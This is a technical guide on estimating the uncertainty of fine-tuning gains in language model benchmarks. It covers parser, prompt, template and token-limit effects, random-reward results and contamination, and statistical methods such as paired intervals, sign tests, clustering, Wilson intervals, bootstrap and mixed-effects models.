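*What Broke & Why* reports run noise of about 5 points in its own experiments. With that much noise, 80% power requires 16 runs per arm to detect a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2. Few teams can do this many runs, and even 16 may be infeasible for a large model.

The objection is much weaker where question and answer noise dominate. In Kotawala's 40 comparisons, pairing typically cut the number of questions needed by more than half, and it requires no extra answers. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's published formula is the paired one.) Pools with automatic grading and short answers are also easy to enlarge, though the larger pool must still measure the intended skill. Making better use of a fixed number of answers can help too. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) divided 1,100 answers per model between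 new programming tasks and repeats, and used agreement between repeats to narrow the intervals for each model's score. The intervals were a median of 30.6% narrower than with uniform random sampling, about what one would expect from doubling the number of answers.

None of this reduces run noise, but a more stable training recipe might. In *What Broke & Why*, training with a 4-bit version of the model had about a third of the run noise of 16-bit training, which cut the required number of runs from 56 to about 7. But the team would then be measuring the effect under 4-bit training, and the result may not carry over to 16-bit training. Using a smaller model would also save compute, but its results may not carry over to the larger model.

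A team can also use the same number of runs to test fewer variants and repeat each one. Kirouane and Petrocheilos needed only one additional training run for the seed check in the Greek study.

If more training runs aren't feasible, the claim must be narrowed to what the study tested, for example from the recipe to one checkpoint. Claims based on null results need similar limits. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of how stored memories change between models, found a non-significant effect of 0.009 with 172 cases. The smallest effect it could detect was about 0.033, and detecting 0.009 would have taken 10 to 15 times as many cases. The paper therefore concludes that the data fit a small real effect at least as well as no effect.

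## Fix the evaluation settings, which can change the gain

The 6-point gain in the invented study depends on the answer parser, the program that finds the final answer in the model's text. Suppose the parser accepts an answer only if it is on the last line and in a fixed format, so it rejects six correct answers that the base model gave mid-sentence. Fine-tuning taught the model the format, so the parser rejects none of the fine-tuned model's correct answers. A more lenient parser would raise the base model's score from 120 correct answers to 126 and leave the fine-tuned model's at 132. The gain would fall from 6 points to 3, and from 1.75 standard errors to less than one.

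In general, if a setting changes the fine-tuned model's score by d_F and the base model's score by d_B, then

measured gain = gain without the effect + d_F − d_B

With the strict parser, d_F is 0 and d_B is −3 points, so the measured gain is 3 points too high, regardless of how many questions the pool has. Fine-tuning makes unequal effects likely because the model trains with one prompt, token limit and answer format, and researchers usually test it with the same ones.

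### Which answers the parser can read

As noted earlier, Lyu estimated that format explained 82% of a set of gains. Lyu generated each model's answers once and scored them with several parsers. Reinforcement learning raised measured accuracy on multiple-choice tests by 22.5 points on average when the answers were scored with parsers copied from public code, but by 4.0 points when the same texts were scored with a single parser that accepted any clearly stated answer. The base models mostly wrote sentences such as "the answer is B", while the trained models more often put the letter in a LaTeX box, which the public parsers check for first.

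For one pair of models and 500 science questions, the choice of parser even changed the sign of the gain:

| Where the parser looks | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Only in the box | 30.6 |
| In the box or in a stated answer (Lyu's parser) | 9.8 |
| In the box, then for letters in the text | 1.0 |
| On a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Lyu's own parser also biases the results. It missed some options that the base model had written out in full, so 9.8 is too high. In a pilot with a Llama model, the parser produced a loss of 19 points because training had moved the answers away from the places it searches. Comparing the share of each model's answers that the parser can read helps detect this problem. If the shares differ much, the gain partly measures how well the parser reads each model's answers.

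For a 32-billion-parameter model trained with another recipe, however, format accounted for only 2.1% of the gain (95% interval −18.5% to 19.9%). Its base model already boxed nearly every answer when prompted to.

When a judge model does the grading, the layout of what it reads can also change the measured gain. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fill in a checklist of 12 findings from a chest X-ray. A second model then read only the checklist and judged whether a sentence from a medical report was supported. The researchers later rewrote the saved checklists in a fixed order and entered every unmentioned finding as absent. The gain measured by the judge used in training rose from 3.8 to 6.0 points, and the gain measured by an independent judge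 fell from 7.0 to 3.1. Neither change was clear by itself, but the difference between the two changes was 6.2 points, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 10.5.

### Prompts, templates and token limits

A chat template is the fixed text and markers that software puts around a user's message before passing it to the model. Assistant models are trained with a template, but base models may not be. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the official template sharply lowered the scores of two Qwen base models on MATH500. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning then only restored the score the model had reached without a template. Models already trained to follow instructions score lower when the template is left out.

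Rewording a prompt often has little effect on accuracy as long as the answers stay readable. Messing tested four wordings on MMLU and found accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the token limit cut off many responses. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share of the variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. Messing also cites a study in which formatting choices alone changed a model's accuracy by up to 76 points.

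Few-shot prompting puts solved examples in the prompt, which show the model what an answer should look like and how to reach it. The examples therefore tend to help a base model that does not know the format more than a fine-tuned model that does. If a gain is measured without examples, part of it may be improvement that a few examples would have produced without fine-tuning.

A token limit tends to lower the score of whichever model writes longer answers. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), the trained model's answers were 25% shorter than the base model's. With the same reasoning template and a limit of 16,000 tokens for both, training raised accuracy by 7.2 points and cut the share of truncated answers by 8 points, from 9.6% to 1.6%. The drop in truncation could therefore explain the whole gain, although many of the truncated answers would have been wrong anyway. Only a test with a higher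 limit could rule this out.

Training can also make answers much longer. During one run in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the median answer grew from 521 to 3,917 tokens. A 3,000-token limit would have left most of the early answers intact but cut off more than half of the late ones. Over the same period, the share of answers without a valid final answer fell from 40.8% to 2.7%, so some of the improvement may have come just from the model giving a valid final answer more often.

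### Sampling settings, hardware and software

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of such settings in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They scored each of nine widely used models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, 20 times with different sampling seeds. They used AIME'24 (30 problems), AMC'23 (40 problems from another American competition) and MATH500. The same model's score varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24 and up to 13 on AMC'23.

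The paper calls swings of this size standard deviations, which is very unlikely to be right. With independent answers to 30 questions, the standard deviation is at most √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, and the values in the paper's results are all 9 or below. The larger figures are more likely the difference between the best and worst runs.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then varied one setting at a time. Top-p limits sampling to the most probable tokens, taking just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to p. Each temperature and top-p score was an average over several seeds, ten for the two small tests. The last column below shows the estimated range that answer noise alone would typically produce on AIME'24, given a standard deviation of 6 points per run (3.2 in the software comparison, which used three seeds).

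| Setting | Values tried | Largest change in score | Typical range by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | 15 | 6 |
| Top-p | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | 8 | 6 |
| Computer cluster | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Evaluation software | 2 | 4.5 | 2 |

Temperature clearly matters, with higher temperatures giving better peak scores but less stable ones. The evidence for top-p and hardware is weaker than it looks, because each figure is the largest among several models, and chance tends to inflate the largest figure. The effect of software differed between models. One model scored 26.6 under both programs, while another scored 22.2 under one and 17.7 under the other.

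Hardware can probably still change scores, because chips round differently and one changed token can alter everything the model writes afterwards. Messing cites a study that found standard deviations of up to 9 points from hardware differences at temperature zero.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on small tests. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, averaging ten reduces the answer noise in a score to about 1.6 points. Averaging does not correct for a temperature that suits one model better than the other, because all ten runs share that error.

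Published studies rarely use the same values for these settings. Among the 21 models that Hochlehnert and colleagues list, the reported temperatures range from 0 to 0.7, token limits from 3,000 to 32,768, and the number of runs from 1 to 64.

### Standard errors that ignore the choice of settings

A confidence interval based on the standard error s/√n treats the prompt, judge and software as fixed. In Messing's safety and political-ideology examples, this standard error was 53 to 70% smaller than one that also accounted for the choice of judge and prompt.

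Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which comes closest to the problem of measuring a gain, covered 17 models, each tested in up to six harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). Some harnesses suited some models better than others, and this mismatch had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. A harness that raised every model's score equally would not affect comparisons, but the mismatch adds an error of about 3.5 × √2, or 5 points, to the difference between two models tested in the same harness. The published intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard, while Messing's separated none.

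As with question noise, whether to include those 5 points depends on the claim. A paper that calls one model better without naming a harness should include them, but a company that will use one particular harness can leave them out. A change of harness may affect a base model and its fine-tuned version more similarly than it affects two unrelated models, unless the fine-tuning took place inside one of the harnesses.

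### What remained of published gains under common settings

Hochlehnert and colleagues also re-evaluated published models on six mathematics tests. They used the same software and type of machine throughout, and ran ten seeds on each of the three smallest tests and three on each of the others. They gave each model its proper template and the temperature and top-p that worked best for it.

Most of the gains from reinforcement learning on small distilled models shrank. (A distilled model has learned by imitating a larger one, here DeepSeek-R1.) The scores for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and some of its descendants were:

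| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model before reinforcement learning | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 84.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but these almost entirely disappeared. Hochlehnert and colleagues judged that only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the tests.

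That judgement is somewhat too harsh. The paper compares the gains with the spread between single runs of the original model, but averages of ten runs vary only about a third as much. The paper does not count STILL-3's 6-point gain on AIME'24 as significant, but it is about 2.6 standard errors for those 30 problems. A claim about new problems would also have to allow for question noise, and STILL-3 gained only 1.7 points on AIME'25.

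Reinforcement learning did much better when it started from base models that had not been distilled. Three versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained this way scored between 76.5 and 79.4 on MATH500, compared with 64.3 for the base model. Open Reasoner Zero, trained from Qwen2.5-7B, also did well, beating the developer's own instruction-tuned version of that model on five of the six tests. Supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning gave large gains too. OpenThinker, which was trained this way, scored 30.5 on AIME'24, compared with 12.3 for the instruction-tuned model it started from.

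Later results for larger models are also a reason not to dismiss reinforcement learning in general. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from about 8% to 25%. Lyu's result for a model of the same size suggests that such a rise need not be due to a change in answer format.

### When the base model's score is too low

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the base scores in seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning with the developers' figures or with those of Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the papers, the base score was much too low. In several cases, the properly tested base model scored higher than the paper reported after training.

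Two of the papers show how much this can matter. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a Qwen model rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* included a run with no reward, only a training term that encourages more varied output. The table compares their MATH500 results with the base scores reported by Hochlehnert and colleagues.

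| Model and training | Base score, reported | Base score, re-evaluated | Score after training | Reported gain | Gain over re-evaluated base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, reward for format only | 49.4 | 64.3 | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |
| 7B, random reward | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| 7B, reward for wrong answers | 49.4 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| 7B, reward for right answers | 49.4 | 64.3 | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
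| 1.5B, variety term only | 36.0 | 51.7 | 63.4 | 27.4 | 11.7 |

The last column mixes two protocols, which is the main weakness of this kind of argument. Better settings might have raised the trained models' scores too, perhaps by the same 15 points, and then the reported gains would hold. Settling this requires scoring both models under both protocols, which Chandak and colleagues could not do because, as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released.

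The three other models trained from the same base scored 76.5 to 79.4 under the better settings, about the same as the 78.5 reported here for the model rewarded for right answers. This is indirect evidence that the better settings add little after training, so that model's real gain on MATH500 is probably nearer 14 points than 29. No similar comparison exists for the random-reward model.

Chandak and colleagues attribute the low base scores to missed answer formats, unsuitable temperatures, short token limits and a lack of solved examples, all of which can be fixed without further training. They argue that if better settings give the same improvement, the training has mainly taught the model to work with the test setup.

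### Why random rewards seemed to work

A low base score explains only part of the random-reward result, because the gain is still 6.5 points when measured from the higher base score. Another possible explanation is contamination, which means that the model saw the test questions, perhaps with their solutions, during its original training.

Wu and colleagues tested for memorisation by showing models only the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of MATH500 problems and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark published after the Qwen model, that model completed no problems word for word. These results would be very hard to explain without memorisation.

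They then trained the same Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic problems. Rewards for correct answers improved it steadily, while random rewards gave no reliable gain. They argue that random rewards can strengthen a memorised answer once the model has learned the format, because GRPO's limit on the size of each update favours tokens that are already very probable. For example, if a token has a probability of 0.85 and an update may raise it by at most a fifth, the limit is 1.02. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the limit never restricts increases in that token's probability.

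Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a toy problem with two equally good actions, where GRPO came to prefer whichever one the model had favoured at the start. But a bias towards existing habits can occur without contamination. Shao and colleagues point to a different habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which often reasons by writing code without running it. Its answers are right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to more than 90%, even when the rewards were meaningless.

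The arithmetic experiment cannot distinguish between these accounts, because long calculations differ from competition problems in many ways besides being new, and Wu and colleagues also used a graded reward there instead of right-or-wrong grading. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists a third explanation, that strong models of any family can gain from random rewards, and describes the question as open. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), even training on strings of random tokens had very different effects depending on whether a mathematics instruction came before them.

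Shao and colleagues found that meaningless rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo models. The same kind of rewards changed the Qwen model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points on AIME 2025, whose problems were written after that model's training data ended. A study should therefore include questions newer than the base model and, if possible, a second model family. An arm trained with random rewards shows how much of the gain does not depend on correct rewards.

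### The same settings for both models, or the best for each

Suppose the team in the invented study tries two prompts. Prompt A is the one used in fine-tuning, and prompt B includes solved examples.

| | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both with prompt A | 60 | 66 | 6 |
| Both with prompt B | 64 | 65 | 1 |
| Each with its better prompt | 64 | 66 | 2 |

The argument for identical settings is that only the model changes, so the gain is what a user gets by replacing the base model and changing nothing else. But someone has to choose the settings, and if they come from the training run, as prompt A does, they favour the fine-tuned model even though both models receive the same text.

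Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning temperature and top-p for each model separately, then keeping them fixed across tasks. The gain then measures what fine-tuning adds beyond careful use of the base model, which is the better comparison for anyone deciding whether to pay for training. But picking the best of several settings also favours lucky scores, so researchers need to try the same number of settings on each model, using questions outside the evaluation pool.

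It is also unclear what "best settings" should include. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) supplied base models with the opening tokens of their answers, and in several cases this matched the results of reinforcement learning, though it found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B. If such an opening counts as a setting, the gain from training may vanish, but the training is still useful to users who would never find the opening themselves.

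Train-before-test goes further and gives every model the same short training on the task before scoring it. This removes differences in how familiar the models are with the format. *No Second Run* (2026), a report on building a 30-billion-parameter base model, fine-tunes competing base models on identical data before comparing them, because further training can change how they rank. It also estimates what intermediate versions of its own model can do by taking each one's best score over several protocols. Lyu describes a study by Kun Wang and Reinhard Heckel that used reinforcement learning to adapt models to each benchmark before testing. The fine-tuned models then lost most of their advantage over their base models.

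Train-before-test suits claims about general ability, for instance that training on mathematics made a model better at science. It is much less suitable for testing whether training on a task improves performance on that task, because giving the base model similar training removes most of the effect under study. The extra training also adds its own run noise.

Sometimes two settings give different gains and both matter. Kaplan found that a model fine-tuned on partly harmful medical advice behaved almost normally as long as it reasoned before answering, even when three-quarters of that advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour grew steadily worse as the harmful share increased. Since operators often turn reasoning off to save money, testing only one mode would mislead some of them.

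### What to report

Readers need enough detail to reproduce both scores. If a setting differs between the models, the report should give both values and explain how the team chose them.

| Setting | What to state |
|---|---|
| Models | exact checkpoints and numerical precision |
| Prompt | full text, system message, chat template, solved examples |
| Sampling | temperature, top-p, answers per question, seeds |
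| Length | token limit, reasoning on or off, share of answers cut off for each model |
| Parser and grader | name and version, share of answers it could read for each model |
| Software and hardware | evaluation program, inference program, versions, type of chip |
| Tuning | settings tried for each model and the questions used to choose them |

Saving the models' answers is even more useful than listing every setting, because anyone can then apply another parser without rerunning the models. In Lyu's survey of recent releases, developers did not explain how they had obtained three of the 17 out-of-domain multiple-choice results.

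A sensitivity table shows how much the gain moves when one setting changes at a time. Here is one for the invented study, with eight answers per question:

| Change from the main protocol | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Gain | Unreadable answers, base / fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 | 5% / 1% |
| New sampling seeds only | 60.6 | 65.8 | 5.2 | 5% / 1% |
| Lenient parser, same answers | 63.0 | 66.0 | 3.0 | 1% / 1% |
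| Four solved examples in the prompt | 63.2 | 66.3 | 3.1 | 1% / 1% |
| Double the token limit | 60.5 | 67.1 | 6.6 | 4% / 0% |
| Temperature 0.3 instead of 0.8 | 61.1 | 66.4 | 5.3 | 4% / 1% |

The row with new seeds shows how much the gain moves when nothing else changes. With eight answers per question, answer noise alone gives the difference between two gains a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the token-limit and temperature rows are no cause for concern. With one answer per question, the standard error would be about 4 points and the table would show mostly noise. The parser row has no answer noise because it rescores the same texts. Solved examples remove about as much of the gain as the lenient parser does, and both reduce the base model's unreadable answers to 1%. About half of the 6 points therefore probably comes from the answer format.

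## Compute an interval for the gain

Suppose the team in the invented study has settled on its evaluation settings and still measures a gain of 6 points. The usual 95% interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so the main difficulty is choosing the right standard error. Miller gives separate formulas for models that answered different questions, models that answered the same questions, and questions that come in related groups.

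### Unpaired and paired intervals

If only the two scores and their standard errors are available, the standard error of the gain is

SE = √(SE_F² + SE_B²)

where F is the fine-tuned model and B the base model. In the invented example the two standard errors are 3.35 and 3.46 points, so the gain has a standard error of 4.8 points and an interval from −3.4 to 15.4.

If both models answered the same questions and the team kept the individual rewards, it can do better:

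1. For each question, subtract the base model's reward from the fine-tuned model's. Call the difference dᵢ.
2. Average the n differences to get the gain, d̄.
3. Compute SE = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ).
4. Report d̄ ± 1.96 × SE.

With 200 questions, replacing n(n − 1) with n² moves the limits by only a few hundredths of a point, so the table below uses n². When each model gives several answers to a question, step 1 uses the model's average reward on that question. The table's last row assumes that the team collected eight answers per question and again observed a gain of 6 points.

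| Analysis | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 4.8 | −3.4 to 15.4 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 3.4 | −0.7 to 12.7 |
| Paired, eight answers per question | 2.0 | 2.1 to 9.9 |

Only the last interval excludes zero.

Readers who have no question-level results can still work out the paired standard error if the report prints the correlation between the two models' rewards:

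SE = √(SE_F² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_F × SE_B × correlation)

The correlation in the invented example is 0.49, which again gives 3.4 points. Miller recommends reporting the correlation with the gain, the standard error and the interval.

Without either, only an unpaired analysis is possible. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) had to use one when they reanalysed a study of mathematical reasoning. The study had tested 25 models on 100 school problems and on variants with changed names and numbers, and concluded that models did worse on the variants. An unpaired test found a significant difference for only four of the 25 models, and one of those four had done better on the variants. This is weak evidence that the other 21 were unaffected. At a score of 80%, the 100 original problems alone contribute a standard error of 4 points, so the test would usually miss a drop of 5 points.

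### An exact test on the questions that changed

For right-or-wrong rewards with one answer per question, the sign test (also called the exact McNemar test) uses only the 48 questions on which the models disagree. If neither model were better, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either, like a coin toss. The chance of 30 or more heads in 48 tosses is 0.056. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p = 0.11. With 48 disagreements, the split would have to be at least 32 to 16, a gain of 8 points, for p to fall below 0.05.

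The test needs no normal approximation, so it is valid for pools of any size. Its p-values are slightly too large because the number of heads can only take whole values. The mid-p variant counts only half the probability of the exact split observed, and gives a p-value of 0.085 here. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends this variant for pools of 15 to 100 questions.

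Suppose instead that the fine-tuned model had correctly answered every question the base model did, plus 12 more. The scores would still be 60 and 66, but the sign test would give p = 0.0005 and the paired interval would run from 2.7 to 9.3. Reports should therefore state how many questions changed in each direction.

The sign test ignores the size of each difference, so it loses information when rewards are graded or averaged over several answers. A permutation test uses the sizes. It randomly flips or keeps the sign of each question's difference, recomputes the gain, and repeats this thousands of times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a gain at least as far from zero as the observed one. When each question has a single answer marked right or wrong, it is the same as the sign test. The evalci library by Chandrahas runs the permutation test from a table of rewards, and for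 12 or fewer questions it uses every combination of signs instead of a random sample.

### Why overlapping intervals are the wrong check

Papers often report a separate interval for each model, and readers check whether the intervals overlap. With eight answers per question, the base model's interval would be 54.4 to 65.6 and the fine-tuned model's would be 60.7 to 71.3. These overlap by almost 5 points, although the paired interval for the gain excludes zero.

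Two intervals are fully separate only if the scores differ by more than 1.96 × (SE_F + SE_B), which is 10.9 points here. An unpaired test requires a smaller difference, because the squares of independent standard errors add. A paired test requires only 3.9 points, because most of the question noise cancels. Overlapping intervals show very little about whether the scores really differ, but separate intervals do show a real difference, because the standard error of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two standard errors.

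Some readers make the opposite mistake and call a gain significant when the new score falls outside the old model's interval, which ignores the noise in the new score. Wang points out that the Llama 3 report gives intervals of about ±7 points on HumanEval, so by that report's own unpaired method, two models must differ by about √2 × 7, or 10 points, for the difference to be significant. Many of the differences in its table are smaller.

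### Questions that come in clusters

The formulas so far treat the paired differences as independent, but they often aren't. A reading test may have several questions about each passage, a multilingual test may include each problem in ten languages, and a safety test may include paraphrases of each question. If fine-tuning helps a model understand a passage, the model will probably do better on all the questions about that passage.

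Miller's clustered standard error for a gain can be written as

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c [ Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) ]² )

where d_ic is the paired difference on question i of cluster c. The formula first adds up the deviations within each cluster, then squares the totals and adds those. Deviations in the same direction pile up before the squaring and make the standard error larger. If the deviations within a cluster are unrelated, they tend to cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary paired standard error.

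Suppose the 200 questions consist of four questions on each of 50 passages, and the paired differences on the same passage have a correlation of 0.2. For clusters of equal size m, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1) × correlation), which here is √1.6 ≈ 1.26. The paired interval for one answer per question widens from [−0.7, 12.7] to [−2.5, 14.5].

In real evaluations the effect ranges from slight to severe:

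| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |

These are Miller's figures for single scores, in points. The inflation may be smaller for a gain, because passage difficulty shared by both models cancels out of the difference. Some inflation remains if fine-tuning helps much more on some passages than on others.

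Repeated answers to the same question also form a cluster. Averaging them within each question has the same effect as using the clustered formula with the question as the cluster. Without averaging, the interval for eight answers per question would run from 3.6 to 8.4, which is much too narrow.

When groups are nested, the largest related group should be the cluster. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each of 30 questions and based the statistics on the 30 questions rather than the 180 prompts. The formula also needs a fair number of clusters. SWE-bench Verified has only 12 software projects, so a standard error clustered by project would be very noisy.

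### Small pools

The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution. The central limit theorem justifies using it for averages of many independent rewards, but researchers disagree about how many are enough.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulation to test how often different types of interval contain the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each one, simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000. With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true accuracy in only 92.5% of cases, and with fewer questions it did so even less often.

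Most of the shortfall at 100 questions comes from evaluations in which the model gets everything right or everything wrong. The estimated standard error is then zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point. If all accuracies are equally likely, then so is every number of right answers from 0 to N, and this happens in 2 out of N + 1 evaluations, which is 2% of the time with 100 questions, 6% with 30, 18% with 10 and 50% with 3. At 100 questions, these zero-width intervals therefore account for about 2 of the missing 2.5 percentage points. Coverage in the other evaluations is about 94.4%, so the problem is mild for a model that scores 60%.

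The Wilson interval avoids the collapse. It asks which true accuracies would make the observed score unsurprising, and uses the standard error that each candidate accuracy implies instead of the one estimated from the score. With z = 1.96 and observed score p̂, it is

( p̂ + z²/(2N) ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/(4N²) ) ) / (1 + z²/N)

For the base model's 120 right answers out of 200, the Wilson interval is 53.1% to 66.5% and the normal interval is 53.2% to 66.8%. For 180 out of 180, an example in *LatentMD* (2026), the Wilson interval is 97.9% to 100%, while the normal interval contains only the single point 100%.

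Wilson intervals can also fall short of 95% coverage. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that their coverage is mostly within 2.5 percentage points of 95%, but falls to 89% with 11 questions and a true accuracy of 95%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends them for as few as three attempts, which seems too few. If a system succeeds 95% of the time, the interval contains 95% only when all three attempts succeed, which has a probability of 0.95³, or 86%. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

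Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals. For a single score, they first treat all accuracies as equally likely. After S right answers out of N, the accuracy has a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. For a paired gain, they draw 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation, weight each by how well it predicts the observed table of joint successes and failures, and take the same percentiles of the weighted differences in accuracy.

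Paired gains on small pools fail in their own way. Suppose a pool has 20 questions, and the fine-tuned model newly solves four and newly fails none. The normal paired interval runs from 2.0 to 38.0 points, which looks significant, but the sign test gives p = 0.125. An adjustment by Bonett and Price repairs most of this by adding one imaginary question in each direction. With b new successes and c new failures,

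p₁ = (b + 1)/(N + 2), p₂ = (c + 1)/(N + 2)

interval = p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √( (p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / (N + 2) )

The interval for the 20 questions becomes −2.3 to 38.6, in line with the sign test. For the invented pool of 200, it is −0.9 to 12.8, almost the same as before.

Arawjo simulated pools of 15 to 100 questions and recommends the Bonett–Price interval for right-or-wrong rewards. Its coverage was at least 90% in every scenario. A competing method gave narrower intervals on average, but its worst coverage was 80%. The Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues also did worse than Bonett–Price in its worst cases, and it deteriorated above about 125 questions.

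Wang, by contrast, considers the normal distribution adequate above about 100 questions. Wang also shows that the paired variance formula, the bootstrap (described below) and the sign test all give the same answer. That derivation assumes that many questions changed, so it doesn't establish what happens when few did.

The two sides disagree less than the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper suggests. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a cut-off, and argue only that better methods are just as easy to use and do no worse on large pools. Part of the disagreement is about how much error matters. A nominal 95% interval with 92.5% coverage is about 10% too narrow, because its multiplier is effectively 1.78 instead of 1.96. Ignoring clusters can make an interval only a third as wide as it should be.

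For a paired gain, the number of changed questions matters more than the size of the pool. Six changes are a small sample even in a pool of 500, while 40 are a reasonable one even in a pool of 100. evalci switches to the exact McNemar test when fewer than 25 questions changed, and the same threshold is sensible for switching to the Bonett–Price interval. In the invented study, with 48 changes, the choice of method moves the limits by a few tenths of a point, while pairing moves them by nearly 3 points.

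### The bootstrap, for questions and for training runs

The bootstrap estimates how a gain would vary by drawing new samples from the data already collected:

1. Draw 200 questions from the pool of 200, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each question drawn, keep all of both models' answers together.
3. Compute the gain on this resampled pool.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the gains.

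Step 2 preserves the pairing. If the questions come in clusters, step 1 should draw whole clusters, as evalci's clustered version does.

In the invented study, the bootstrap interval is close to the paired formula's −0.7 to 12.7. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages and reserves it for complicated estimates or sampling schemes. It also doesn't solve the problem of small pools. If the model answered every question correctly, every resample will contain only correct answers, and the interval will again have zero width. In Arawjo's simulations, no bootstrap method reached 95% coverage for paired right-or-wrong data, even with 100 questions. The interval that evalci prints beside each paired test also calls for caution, because it is a bootstrap interval.

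When each arm has several training runs, a two-level bootstrap resamples runs as well as questions. Each round draws runs with replacement within each arm, draws one set of questions to use for every run, then computes the difference between the arms' averages. In principle, the resulting interval supports claims about the training recipe.

Resampling runs works very badly when there are only three. The three fine-tuned models gained 6, 3 and 7.5 points, so if only the runs are resampled, the average always lies between 3 and 7.5. All three draws pick the worst run 3.7% of the time, and the best run equally often. Both exceed the 2.5% cut off at each end, so the 95% interval is exactly 3 to 7.5. The t distribution gives a more realistic interval because it allows for a standard deviation estimated from very few values. The mean gain is 5.5, its standard error over runs is 2.3/√3 = 1.3, and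 the multiplier for three runs is 4.3 instead of 1.96. The interval is −0.2 to 11.2, even before allowing for new questions or noise in the base model's score. A two-level bootstrap is reasonable with ten or more runs per arm. With two or three, it is better to report every run's gain and use the t distribution.

### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model handles pairing, clusters and runs in one regression. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, writes the score of model m on question i as

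score = overall mean + effect of model m + effect of question i + noise

The model effects are fixed, which means that the regression estimates each one, and the difference between two of them is the gain. The question effects are random. The regression treats them as draws from a population and mainly estimates their variance. With two models and a complete set of answers, this reproduces the paired test exactly. The advantage comes with more models, or when some answers are missing. (Comparing many models also increases the risk of false positives, which needs a separate correction.)

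Leaving out a term can undo the pairing without warning. Mandujano Reyes compared six models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects and at first included an effect for the subject but not for the question. The standard error of a difference was 1.57 points, about what an unpaired analysis would give. Adding the question effect reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 of the ordinary paired test.

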